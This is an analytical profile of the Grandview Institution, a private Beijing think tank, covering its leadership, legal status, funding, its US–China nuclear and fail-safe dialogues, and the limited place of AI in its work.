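# The Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank on international relations

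## What Grandview is: founding, leadership, legal form and money

The Grandview Institution (国观智库, sometimes "Grandview Institute") is a private think tank in Beijing that studies international relations and hosts unofficial talks between Chinese and American former officials, retired officers and scholars. The talks are mostly about nuclear weapons and the risk of a crisis between the two countries. They now also cover artificial intelligence, as one of the technologies that affect nuclear security. Ren Libo, a former foreign correspondent, founded Grandview in 2013 and was still running it in 2025.

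Grandview publishes less than the average think tank, both in China and worldwide. On Think Tanks, an international directory of policy institutes, records five Grandview publications a year from 2022 to 2024. The 2024 average was 23 for Chinese think tanks and 57 worldwide.

### What a Track II dialogue is

Diplomats sort talks between countries into numbered tracks. Track I talks are between officials who can commit their governments. In Track II talks, former officials, retired officers and experts meet unofficially, and nothing they agree on is binding. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with people who hold no office.

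In *Talk, Talk, Talk*, Zhu Junwei (2024), then head of Grandview's Center for American Studies, explained why non-binding talks are worth holding. She focused on strategic stability, roughly the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers has reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. She saw three causes for Beijing's refusal to open official talks on it with Washington.

One was that the two sides disagreed about what the term covers. In 2017 officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) proposed a broad dialogue on politics, the economy, science and technology, and the Americans turned it down in favour of a narrower one. Another was that Washington wants both countries to be open about their nuclear forces, which Beijing considers unfair when the United States has an estimated 5,044 warheads and China an estimated 500 (a figure Beijing disputes). The last was China's inexperience.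 It had never taken part in intergovernmental talks of this kind, and military reforms and personnel changes had put new people in charge who lacked a deep grasp of the concepts.

Zhu thinks unofficial talks can help with each of these. Scholars can try out definitions and look for principles both sides accept, and Chinese participants can learn the technical side before anything official depends on it. AI comes up under the first, because some participants want a strategic stability agenda to include AI, cyber and outer space, while others would limit it to crises and arms racing.

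Zhu's case is reasonable, but her employer hosted such talks, and she gives no example of an unofficial agreement that governments later took up. She also concedes that the existing dialogues are not enough.

### Ren Libo and the senior researchers

Ren was the Pyongyang correspondent of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, before he set up Grandview in May 2013. He told Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, that he wanted it to be a "research-type" think tank (Li 2018, *国观智库创始人任力波:中外智库需要全面交流*, "Grandview founder Ren Libo: Chinese and foreign think tanks need full exchange"). He said China already had media-type and public-relations-type think tanks, but not much of an atmosphere for research. He also said that gaining influence on decisions would take years of work on methods and staff, and that people who wanted it should work cautiously and without fanfare.

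The interview took place on 10 December 2018, the day Grandview set up an academic committee. Its chair was Zhang Yunling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body. Ten specialists in international affairs joined as members, including Xu Qiyu, deputy director of the strategic studies institute at the military's National Defence University, and Xue Li, who ran a research office on international strategy at CASS. Although Grandview had no formal parent, it drew part of its academic standing from state research institutions, probably because China's senior security scholars tend to work there.

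Ren remains the one constant at the top. On Think Tanks lists him as sole founder and as leader in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Grandview's most senior researcher is Zhang Tuosheng. China Daily's *Institution launches report on US-China relations and global impact* (2024) gave his title as chief research fellow. By April 2025 he also directed Grandview's Northeast Asia research centre, according to *The 2nd China-U.S. Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue Held* (2025), published by the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), a Hong Kong body that has supported Grandview's US–China security dialogue. *Zhang Tuosheng*, his author page on the commentary site China-US Focus, also lists him as a member of the academic committee of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The ten articles on that page dated between April 2023 and December 2025 cover US–China relations,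 nuclear dialogue, the Korean peninsula and world order. None of their summaries mentions AI.

Zhu Junwei came to Grandview after almost 20 years in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to *Junwei ZHU*, a biography from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, which works on nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament. She took a bachelor's degree in Russian and a master's in military science at the PLA University of Foreign Languages. She then worked as an analyst in the General Staff Department and later in the Strategic Support Force, the branch then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare.

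Shen Dingli came to Grandview from academia. He received a science doctorate from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1989 and spent the next two years at Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher in arms control, according to Huanqiu's *沈丁立* (2020). In 2002 he advised UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan on planning for his second term. At Fudan he became executive dean of the Institute of International Studies and director of the Center for American Studies. *Dingli Shen*, a profile by GESDA, a science diplomacy foundation in Geneva, also lists both posts.

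Zhu and Shen have both directed Grandview's Center for American Studies. Zhu signed articles as director in December 2024 and still held the post at a dialogue on 24–25 April 2025. By the next round, on 16–17 December 2025, Shen, whom CUSEF (2025) described as a retired Fudan professor, had replaced her. Shen is the most recent director on record, though China-US Focus' *Zhu Junwei* still lists Zhu under that title. Zhu now directs the Horizon Insights Centre, a Chinese think tank that, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhu Junwei*, does macroeconomic analysis and investment strategy.

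An arms control academic succeeded a military analyst at the centre. It is hard to tell whether this also changed what the centre works on, because both had already written about nuclear risk and the United States.

### From the sea to the United States

Grandview started with other subjects and took up nuclear dialogue and AI later. Its self-description on On Think Tanks lists research on "marine strategy and the blue economy", border protection and counter-terrorism, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad) and overseas investment in general. It claims more than 100 experts from universities, government, media and business. Since it produces only five publications a year, these must be people it can call on rather than staff.

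Grandview's description in the On Think Tanks directory doesn't mention AI, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the text is probably old. On Think Tanks last updated the entry in March 2025, but took its information from Grandview's website and a 2016 report on Chinese think tanks. The entry doesn't mention the United States, which by 2025 had been a main subject of Grandview's work for some time. The address is also doubtful. The directory puts Grandview on the sixth floor of an office building in Haidian district, but China Daily reported in January 2024 that its headquarters were in a traditional courtyard. Such a directory records what an institution once wanted to be known for, so it can't establish what Grandview now says about its mission or AI.

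In a 2018 interview, Ren said Grandview had built a database to collect maritime information bearing on China from around the world in real time, and had used data models to rank Belt and Road countries by their value to investors. After five years of this, it had begun to take on international work. It had held a dialogue with Southeast Asian think tanks, another on maritime questions across the Taiwan Strait, and a forum on private Chinese companies and the Belt and Road. It had also launched three series of international dialogues, on ocean governance, cooperation with Belt and Road countries, and China–US relations.

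The third series seems to have become Grandview's main activity. In July 2023, 25 former political figures, retired officers and scholars from the two countries met in Bangkok to work out what the relationship might look like in 2035. The meeting was part of a 12-month project with PAX sapiens, a philanthropic foundation concerned with preventable catastrophes. Grandview presented the resulting report in Beijing the following January, with four scenarios named Drift, War, Blocs and Networks. The December 2025 dialogue, which Grandview organised with the British mediation charity Inter Mediate, discussed the effect of AI on nuclear security. Grandview thus came to AI through its security work, some seven years after it opened its American series, and nothing in its early programme pointed towards AI governance as a separate field.

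### A company or a civil organisation?

Sources seem to disagree on whether Grandview is a company or a civil organisation, which are different legal forms. On Think Tanks gives its business model as "For profit" and its institutional affiliation as none. A 2025 Ford Foundation grant to Grandview went to Beijing Grandview International Consulting Company Limited. But *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec 2024), a study from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), uses Grandview as an example of a type of think tank that, according to the study, must register as a civil organisation with the Ministry of Civil Affairs.

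Their typology sorts Chinese think tanks by how close they stand to public bodies:

- **Official** think tanks are units of the party or the government. Communist Party secretaries lead them, and they have the most direct effect on policy and the least freedom in research. The State Council's Development Research Center is one.
- **Semi-official** think tanks belong to a public organisation such as a university, which oversees them and can veto what they do. Grünberg and Stec put CASS here, and also the Chongyang Institute, which Renmin University hosts although most of its money is private.
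- **Civil** think tanks have no public parent. They have the least direct effect on policy and often poor access to data, and since no institution funds them, many do commercial work. Grandview is in this group.

Since 2017, think tanks registered with the ministry have been subject to what Grünberg and Stec call a "dual responsibility" system. A second body, either a government department or the Federation of Social Science, acts as sponsor and reviews the think tank's political work, party building, personnel, seminars and exchanges with foreigners. A think tank that loses its sponsor can also lose its registration.

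Grandview may consist of two legal bodies, a company that signs contracts and takes grants and a civil organisation on the ministry's register. It seems likelier that there is only the company, and that Grünberg and Stec placed Grandview in the civil group because it has no public parent, then stated the registration rule for the group as a whole. Their typology is based on affiliation, and they cite no registration for Grandview itself, whereas the company appears under its full name in a funder's accounts. An entry for Grandview in the ministry's register would disprove this reading. The "For profit" label in a directory may reflect only the company form and does not mean that anyone draws profits.

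The difference has some practical importance because the "dual responsibility" review covers foreign exchanges, which are the core of Grandview's recent work, and a body that is only a company would not fall under it by that route. But Grünberg and Stec find that private think tanks also work under political control, and that room for truly independent ones has become negligible. Their example is the Unirule Institute of Economics, which five economists founded in 1993 to promote market reform and which had to close in 2019.

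### Money

One sum is public, a $145,000 grant that the Ford Foundation approved for Grandview's company in February 2025, to run from March 2025 to February 2026. The grant's title, Ford Foundation's *For the promotion of scholarly exchange on US-China relations* (2025), is also its stated purpose, and the database entry does not mention AI. The grant comes to about $12,000 a month, which would pay for a few researchers or a good deal of travel but hardly for a whole institution. It may have supported the April and December 2025 rounds of the security dialogue, since both fell within the grant period, but Ford does not link the money to either.

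It is unclear what Grandview's other backers contributed. PAX sapiens was its partner in the scenario project and the consultancy Reos Partners ran the process, but China Daily's account does not specify who paid for what. CUSEF says it "supported" the December 2025 dialogue, which could mean money, organisation or both.

The Chinese state may also be a source of income. Grandview says it offers the central government policy recommendations, through independent research reports and "government special reports", and researches public policy and industrial development for local governments. It names no ministry, province, report or fee. The claim is also advertising, since a Beijing consultancy gains by seeming close to power, and it doesn't show that any official commissioned or read a given paper. Still, it fits the company form and the commercial habits that Grünberg and Stec describe, and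 there is no particular reason to doubt that Grandview did some work of this kind. Without accounts, we can only guess how much of its income comes from government commissions. If much of it does, the state is Grandview's customer, though not its parent, and $145,000 from an American foundation may be a minor part of the budget.

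## The dialogues it hosts, and where AI comes into them

Since 2024 Grandview has taken part in two series of US–China talks. One, the Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue, deals with nuclear policy and crises in general. The other, a pair of workshops, dealt with nuclear fail-safe, meaning safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. AI came up in both as one factor that could make nuclear weapons more dangerous. Grandview doesn't seem to have hosted a dialogue devoted to AI. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington run one, which reached its fourteenth round in February 2026, according to the Tsinghua centre involved (CISS, 2026).

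Almost all public information about Grandview's talks comes from the organisations that ran or supported them. Their accounts are good evidence of who met, where and on what subject, since the prominent people they name could easily object to a false report, but poor evidence of who said what or whether the talks affected policy. Such talks are often off the record, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) said of a similar dialogue it held with another Chinese partner in October 2025, and organisers have little reason to announce that a meeting went badly. Participants occasionally publish their own impressions. After a different arms control dialogue, the Chinese security scholar Liu Chong was fairly hopeful that China and the United States could manage what Moscow and Washington had managed in the Cold War (Liu 2024, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*). Similar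 first-hand accounts of Grandview's meetings would be more informative than the organisers' notices.

### What strategic stability means

Zhu Junwei used "strategic stability" in its nuclear sense, which has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first, and it depends on each side trusting that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to hit back. Arms race stability means that neither side has a reason to build more weapons. The two can conflict. If a country digs more missile silos, it may feel safer in a crisis, but its rival then sees a reason to build more weapons.

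New technology can upset both. For instance, if AI made missile submarines or mobile launchers much easier to find, their owner might fear losing them and plan to fire early, or might build more as a precaution.

Governments also use "strategic stability" more loosely. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the White House described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House applied it to the relationship as a whole, so this use does not show that the leaders had taken up the nuclear agenda of the unofficial talks.

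### The Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue

The first round reportedly took place in Beijing in September 2024. CUSEF gives no details of that round in its accounts of the later ones, so the date, participants and host remain unconfirmed.

The second round met in Jiaxing, in Zhejiang province, on 24–25 April 2025. CUSEF listed five topics:

- China–US relations in Donald Trump's second term
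- the two countries' nuclear strategies and policies
- the nuclear situation worldwide
- potential crises and conflicts between the two countries
- how to prevent and manage those crises

None of the topics mentions AI. It may have come up anyway, perhaps in the discussion of crises, but there is no evidence that it did. The stated conclusion was only that the two sides differed on a lot and urgently needed more exchange in some important fields.

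Grandview's role in the Jiaxing meeting is uncertain. In a second notice on the meeting, CUSEF (2025) again called itself a co-organiser without naming the other one. Grandview is a plausible co-organiser because two of the three Chinese experts CUSEF named, Zhang Tuosheng and Zhu Junwei, came from there. The third was Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington.

CUSEF named Grandview and Inter Mediate as the organisers of the third round, held in Beijing on 16–17 December 2025. The agenda covered traditional nuclear deterrence, the effect of emerging technologies and AI on nuclear security, crisis prevention and risk management.

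The same four senior Americans attended both 2025 rounds: Stephen Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Rose Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control; and James Ellis, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. No Chinese participant was named in both. Those named in December included Shen Dingli of Grandview, the Peking University professor Jia Qingguo, the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo, and Sun Xiangli of the strategic studies centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

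All eight members of the group came from diplomacy, the armed forces, nuclear weapons research or the study of international relations, which made them well suited to discuss nuclear risk but less obviously suited to discuss AI. They knew a good deal about how a false warning affects a commander, and probably less about how a machine-learning system produces one.

AI is also missing from the December conclusions. Participants generally agreed that the two countries should keep talking about strategic security and explore talks among the P5, the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). They thought 2026 could be a critical window for improving relations, and saw room for cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, non-proliferation and countering nuclear terrorism. They may have found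 little to agree on about AI, or CUSEF may have left it out of a short notice. There seems to be no public record of a 2026 round.

### The fail-safe workshops

Grandview hosted both fail-safe workshops in Beijing, with support from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI also gave the project a grant, according to APLN's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* (2025).

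The workshops promoted the fail-safe review, in which a government asks experienced people, such as retired nuclear scientists and officers, to look for weaknesses in its own nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. The government needs no treaty, negotiation or foreign inspection, and it can keep the results secret. The United States has carried out two such reviews, in 1990–1992 and 2022–2024. The idea suits China better than most arms control because it avoids the objection Zhu Junwei described, that openness about nuclear forces is unfair to the side with fewer warheads.

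The first workshop, on 11–13 October 2024, spent some of its time on what to call the thing. "Fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese, and NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records four candidates:

- 核失控安全, roughly safety against losing control of nuclear weapons
- 核武器事故后果管理, or dealing with the aftermath of an accident with a nuclear weapon
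- 预防核失控, or stopping a loss of nuclear control before it happens
- 非刻意核使用安全, "safeguarding unintentional nuclear use"

These would produce rather different reviews. Managing the consequences of an accident starts after something has gone wrong, whereas fail-safe is mostly meant to prevent accidents. "Unintentional use" fits a launch on a false warning well but a rogue officer's launch badly, since he would fire on purpose. Participants thought a definition in Chinese military language would work better than an academic one, because political and military leaders would have to understand and support it.

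They also discussed specific measures, including "no first use" policies, mechanisms to destroy a missile after launch, checks on the reliability of personnel, ways to give leaders more time to decide, and the sharing of early-warning data about missile launches. NTI mentions AI once in its summary, where it says that AI, cyber threats and the modernisation of nuclear forces could together further cut the time leaders have for a nuclear decision.

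The second visit lasted from 11 to 14 October 2025, although APLN dates the workshop to the first two days. Former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz led the American delegation. NTI also listed James Ellis as a member of the delegation, and Shen Dingli took part as a member of APLN, so the two series have some American and Chinese participants in common.

This time the agenda included emerging technologies. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* again mentions AI by name only once, in a list of possible topics for future work. The concern was that cyber tools, AI, space-based systems and other new technologies could create vulnerabilities in national nuclear systems that could lead to unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. Participants wanted to discuss emerging technologies more broadly in later meetings. NTI reports no proposal for a rule on AI or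 a limit on where a military may use it.

NTI's summary mainly lists agreed points and records no disagreements, though there presumably were some. The organisers planned to continue "joint efforts to promote a fail-safe review in China", which suggests that Beijing had not committed to one. Participants recognised that a review achieves only so much until its recommendations are carried out, which took several years and ran across two presidencies after the American review of 1990–1992. They also saw a diplomatic risk in approaching nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, since this might look like recognition of their nuclear status.

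The workplan for 2025–2026 was ambitious. It included:

- raising the talks to Track 1.5
- American participation in an arms control forum that China's defence ministry would host in Changsha in 2026
- a joint or coordinated statement on fail-safe by the two governments, or one by the P5
- a possible workshop with experts from all five P5 countries
- a third dialogue in Beijing around October 2026

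The step up to Track 1.5 is smaller than it sounds, because serving Chinese officials had already attended both workshops, according to NTI. It is unclear whether the third dialogue took place. In July 2026, NTI returned to China for unofficial talks on nuclear security with two other hosts, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center. NTI said these talks had taken place several times since 2018, so Grandview is one of several Chinese partners.

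The best evidence of Grandview's standing is that its staff accompanied the delegation to meetings with senior officials on 13 October, the day after the 2025 workshop. Ren Libo and Zhang Yi, a senior research fellow at Grandview, went with the delegation to the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's International Department, which handles the party's foreign relations. Not every private consultancy could join a former American energy secretary on such visits. But APLN does not say that Grandview arranged the meetings, and neither APLN nor NTI reports that the officials promised anything.

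### How AI could cause a mistaken launch

NTI did not spell out how AI might lead to a mistaken launch. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows one way it could happen.

Suppose a country uses an AI system to read the data from its early-warning satellites and pick out missile attacks from everything else that is hot or moves fast. The system examines 10,000 unusual events a year and wrongly labels one in 100,000 of them an attack, so it raises a false alarm about once in ten years. Suppose too that it never misses a real attack, and that the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in a thousand. The probability that an alarm is real is then

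0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%.

About 99 alarms in 100 would be false. An officer who knows only that the system handles harmless events correctly 99.999% of the time could easily conclude that nearly every alarm is real.

Now put the system into a crisis:

1. The rival fires a salvo of conventional missiles in an exercise. The AI system learned mostly from simulated attacks, because there are no real nuclear attacks of this kind to learn from, and it classes the salvo as a nuclear strike.
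2. A second system should check the result against radar. It takes the first system's output as one of its inputs, and so tends to agree. The officers on duty count two confirmations where they really have one.
3. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. Detection, analysis and the call to the leader use up much of that, and leave perhaps ten minutes.
4. The leader believes that the country will lose its missiles if it waits, and orders a launch.

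A real attack is more likely in a crisis than in an ordinary year, so the leader would be right to take the alarm more seriously than the 1% figure suggests. But military activity also increases in a crisis, so there are more events that the system can misread.

In this example, a human gives the order in a hurry and on bad information. A rule that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons would not have prevented it, but several measures from the 2024 workshop might have. Shared launch data could have identified the exercise, a policy of waiting out an attack would have removed the pressure to fire, and a destruct mechanism would have let the leader take the order back.

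AI could also reduce the danger. A better system might raise fewer false alarms than the software it replaces, and faster analysis could give the leader fifteen minutes to decide instead of ten. The effect on risk depends a lot on whether governments keep the extra time for thinking or plan to respond sooner.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May 2026 that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. This is a separate risk that involves no warning system. Her suggested remedies included a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents.

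### Official talks on AI

The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, before the subject appeared in any account of Grandview's dialogues. Their nuclear talks were stalled at the time. China had declined to schedule a follow-up to a November 2023 arms control meeting and had given no substantive answer to three American proposals for reducing risk, according to US officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Beijing was apparently more willing to talk about AI than about nuclear weapons, so unofficial talks filled a larger gap on the nuclear side.

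The Geneva talks produced no joint statement and no project. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's account of the meeting indicated that there would be a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time. Formal AI talks then stopped for about two years.

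One result of this period came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. There is no good evidence linking the statement to the first fail-safe workshop, which Grandview had hosted only a month earlier. NTI's summary of the workshop contains no proposal for such a statement, and according to the newsletter, it came out of the Geneva talks. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning that leads up to it. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to build on it with more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk, and considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

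Official talks resumed in 2026 under Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump, however, told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit later that week, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*,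 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command of the technology (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement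 would go well beyond the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but the claim rests on Bessent's description. It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place.

The official AI channel has little in common with Grandview's dialogues. Trade negotiators opened it, and its known subjects are model testing, non-state actors and incident alerts, none of which the organisers mention in their accounts of Grandview's talks. The two overlap on AI in military command. If Grandview's meetings do influence government policy, they are more likely to do so through the P5 or future nuclear talks than through the AI channel. Grandview's participants have spent their careers on such talks, and the organisers hoped to take the fail-safe idea there.

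## What it publishes, and its place among Chinese voices on AI governance

Grandview holds its meetings in private, so its published work is a better guide to what its people think. Its English publications are mainly one joint report on what US–China relations might look like in 2035 and a handful of articles by Zhang Tuosheng and Zhu Junwei. Nearly all of this work is about war, nuclear weapons and crises, with a few sentences on AI, most of them about military risk. Grandview's researchers don't seem to have published anything on chips or export controls, although they may have answered journalists' questions about them.

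### Four futures for 2035

Grandview, PAX sapiens and Reos Partners launched the 2035 report in Beijing on 5 January 2024 and at the Brookings Institution in Washington two weeks later. The report uses scenario planning, in which people who may disagree about what will happen write several plausible futures instead of one prediction. Betty Sue Flowers, who explained the method at Brookings, stressed that scenarios "are not forecasts or policy recommendations", according to Gu's *Event Summary* for the Institute for China-America Studies.

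The organisers picked a team, interviewed its members and other experts, collected possible elements for a scenario, and then turned these into four stories. The 25 American and Chinese participants met in Bangkok on 16–20 July 2023, and the team spent another four months editing the text. Adam Kahane of Reos Partners told China Daily that the method protects against two traps: each side working from its own version of reality, and everyone sharing the same version and missing the same things. A mixed team is a sensible guard against the first trap. It probably does less about the second, because people who will spend five days discussing how the two countries might avoid a war are likely to agree on a lot already.

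PAX sapiens described the four futures in a press release, PR Newswire's *New Study Produces Four Scenarios for Possible Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2024):

- Drift: the world goes from crisis to crisis. The two countries compete on many fronts, and crisis diplomacy keeps them out of war.
- War: tensions escalate over the decade and end in a conflict that devastates both countries.
- Blocs: rival groups of countries form and oppose each other in military, economic and diplomatic matters, with no positive contact between them.
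- Networks: the two countries largely decouple, but international institutions and third countries keep global cooperation going.

The two countries don't get on in any of the report's four futures. When Ryan Hass of Brookings asked why, Conor Seyle of PAX sapiens answered that a cooperative scenario would have been dishonest, because the two countries will go on competing. The panel at the Brookings launch then agreed that a "hot war" was inconceivable. Ren Libo argued that China had become better at managing crises over the past decades, and Patricia Kim of Brookings added that a war would damage the prosperity that Beijing puts first. These are decent reasons to think a war unlikely, but Grandview had just spent a year on a project that took the possibility seriously enough to make war one of the four futures.

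Technology features little in the public accounts of the scenarios. Seyle named five themes of the project: mutual mistrust, different approaches to engagement, persistent misunderstanding, a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and domestic politics. None of the people quoted by Gu, China Daily or PAX sapiens, including Seyle, mentioned AI. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official on the Brookings panel, did list protecting advanced American technology from Chinese theft as one aim of US policy.

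Only one account ties technology to a particular future. Sumability's *Experts Predict Bleak Future for US-China Relations*, a machine-made summary of a press article, describes two technology blocs that divide the world and bring down the World Trade Organization. This sounds like Blocs, but such a summary is weak evidence, and there is nothing comparable for Drift, War or Networks. The organisers did not choose to emphasise AI, though it may still figure in the details. The participants were writing in late 2023, about a year after Washington imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China, and it would be strange if 25 experts had ignored the subject.

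The report is also hard to use as a source for Grandview's own opinions. PAX sapiens said that not every participant agreed with every detail, and that the scenarios did not represent the views of the organising and funding institutions. Grandview was one of the organisers, so its most prominent publication is not formally a statement of its views, though it does show what Grandview considered worth a year's work.

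Ren himself expected an outcome closest to Drift. He told the Brookings audience that Chinese think tanks expected a lasting mix of limited competition and limited engagement.

### Zhang Tuosheng on crises

The articles are personal work, and their bylines don't always name Grandview as the employer. In *New Rules for Changing Times*, Zhang (2023) called for new international laws and mechanisms to improve the existing order rather than overthrow it. The byline gives only his position at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). When Peking University summarised the article a month later, in *Prof. Zhang Tuosheng* (2023), it listed him under a third institution, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies. It would be a stretch to treat the article as Grandview's position.

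Zhang's nuclear proposals are more specific. Zhang (2024), in *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen*, argued that diplomats and defence officials from both countries should hold joint talks, with strategic stability as the main goal. He would build that stability on mutual vulnerability, with each side acknowledging that the other could still retaliate after a first strike. He thinks it can't rest on the kind of balance that existed between Washington and Moscow, which had huge arsenals of roughly equal size, because China has far fewer warheads.

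Under the bargain, Washington would have to concede more than Beijing, at least at first. The United States would have to acknowledge that it can't escape Chinese retaliation, while China would join nuclear disarmament only after deep American and Russian cuts. An American sceptic could reply that China's arsenal is growing, and that an arrangement designed for a small arsenal may not suit a much larger one.

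At the end of the proposal, Zhang wrote that the talks should cover the "weaponization of artificial intelligence", along with cybersecurity, outer space, missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. He presumably grouped these because several of them could make it harder for a small nuclear force to survive an attack and retaliate. He did not explain what he meant by the weaponisation of AI or suggest a limit on it.

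Seven months later, in *Challenges Ahead in Crisis Management*, Zhang (2024) named the Korean Peninsula and Taiwan as the most likely and most dangerous sources of a crisis, and the East and South China Seas as two further major risks. He listed AI, along with the air, the sea, outer space and cyberspace, among the areas where an emergency was becoming more likely. He thought such an emergency could happen on its own or as part of one of the four larger crises.

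The same article explains why Beijing distrusts American proposals for "guardrails". China fears they would serve as insurance for Washington, which may feel free to push harder if it knows that a confrontation will stay under control. Chinese officials also point out that the military frictions all occur near China, so the surest way to avoid a crisis would be for American forces to do less there. The argument has some force when one side applies pressure on purpose, but less for accidents, including AI malfunctions, because neither side chooses them and both would want a working phone line when one happens. Zhang himself favours stronger crisis management.

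By late 2025 he had a detailed plan for it. Zhang (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, conceded that the existing hotlines had not worked well in crises and wanted both sides to use them more often and answer faster. He also proposed:

- four regular dialogues, on military staff contacts, security in the Asia-Pacific, arms control, and strategic stability
- mutual notice of ballistic missile launches
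- a joint statement on nuclear fail-safe
- an agreement that neither country would use nuclear weapons first

This time the agenda for the strategic stability talks included cybersecurity, space and fail-safe, but no longer AI. Zhang may not have meant much by the omission, since he was giving examples. Still, the article appeared on 2 December 2025, two weeks before Grandview co-hosted a dialogue with AI on its agenda. Zhang, Grandview's most senior researcher, evidently did not think a crisis management plan had to mention AI.

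### Zhu Junwei on accidents and AI

*Nuclear Fail-Safe* (Zhu, 2024) contains the fullest discussion of AI by anyone at Grandview, in two short paragraphs. Zhu writes mainly about nuclear accidents and false alarms. The Pentagon counted 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000. In 2007 a US bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that should have carried inert warheads. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that holds the launch codes. Zhu argues that nothing worse happened because Russia's leaders had enough time to check the warning.

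Zhu also feared that military AI, together with cyber and space technology, would leave leaders less time to decide. She thought AI would speed up decisions until machines replaced people in some of them, that it could overload leaders with information, and that biases from its training could lead to miscalculation. These worries are plausible, but she gave no example of any of them, and an AI system could also filter information for a leader who has too much of it. She proposed that nuclear-armed states regularly review their safeguards and agree on rules for emerging technologies.

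How much this applies to China depends on how ready its missiles are to fire, which outsiders can't easily check. Zhu wrote that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first reduces the chance of a blunder, and cited experts who believe it lets China store warheads and missiles separately. If China does store them separately, a false alarm from an AI system would be much less dangerous there than in a country with missiles ready to fire. She dismissed reports that China was moving towards launching on warning as unsubstantiated, but conceded that there was little public information. If those reports are right, her warnings about AI apply to China as much as to the United States.

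NTI published a later paper of hers, *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of “Nuclear Failsafe”* (Zhu, 2025), which tests 17 candidate translations for accuracy, lack of ambiguity, readability and how easily a reader could translate them back. The most literal, 核故障安全, has some official backing, since a national committee approved 故障安全 for "failsafe" in 2003. But 故障 usually means a fault in a machine, and fail-safe also covers human error and bad policy. The choice matters for AI as well, because a system can work as its engineers intended and still mislead an officer, and a word for mechanical faults wouldn't cover that case.

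Zhu suggested that Chinese scholars keep discussing the question, perhaps with Japanese and Korean colleagues, and did not take a side herself. She also called, in one sentence, for rules and "clear red lines" in new domains such as cyber, AI and space, but did not propose any.

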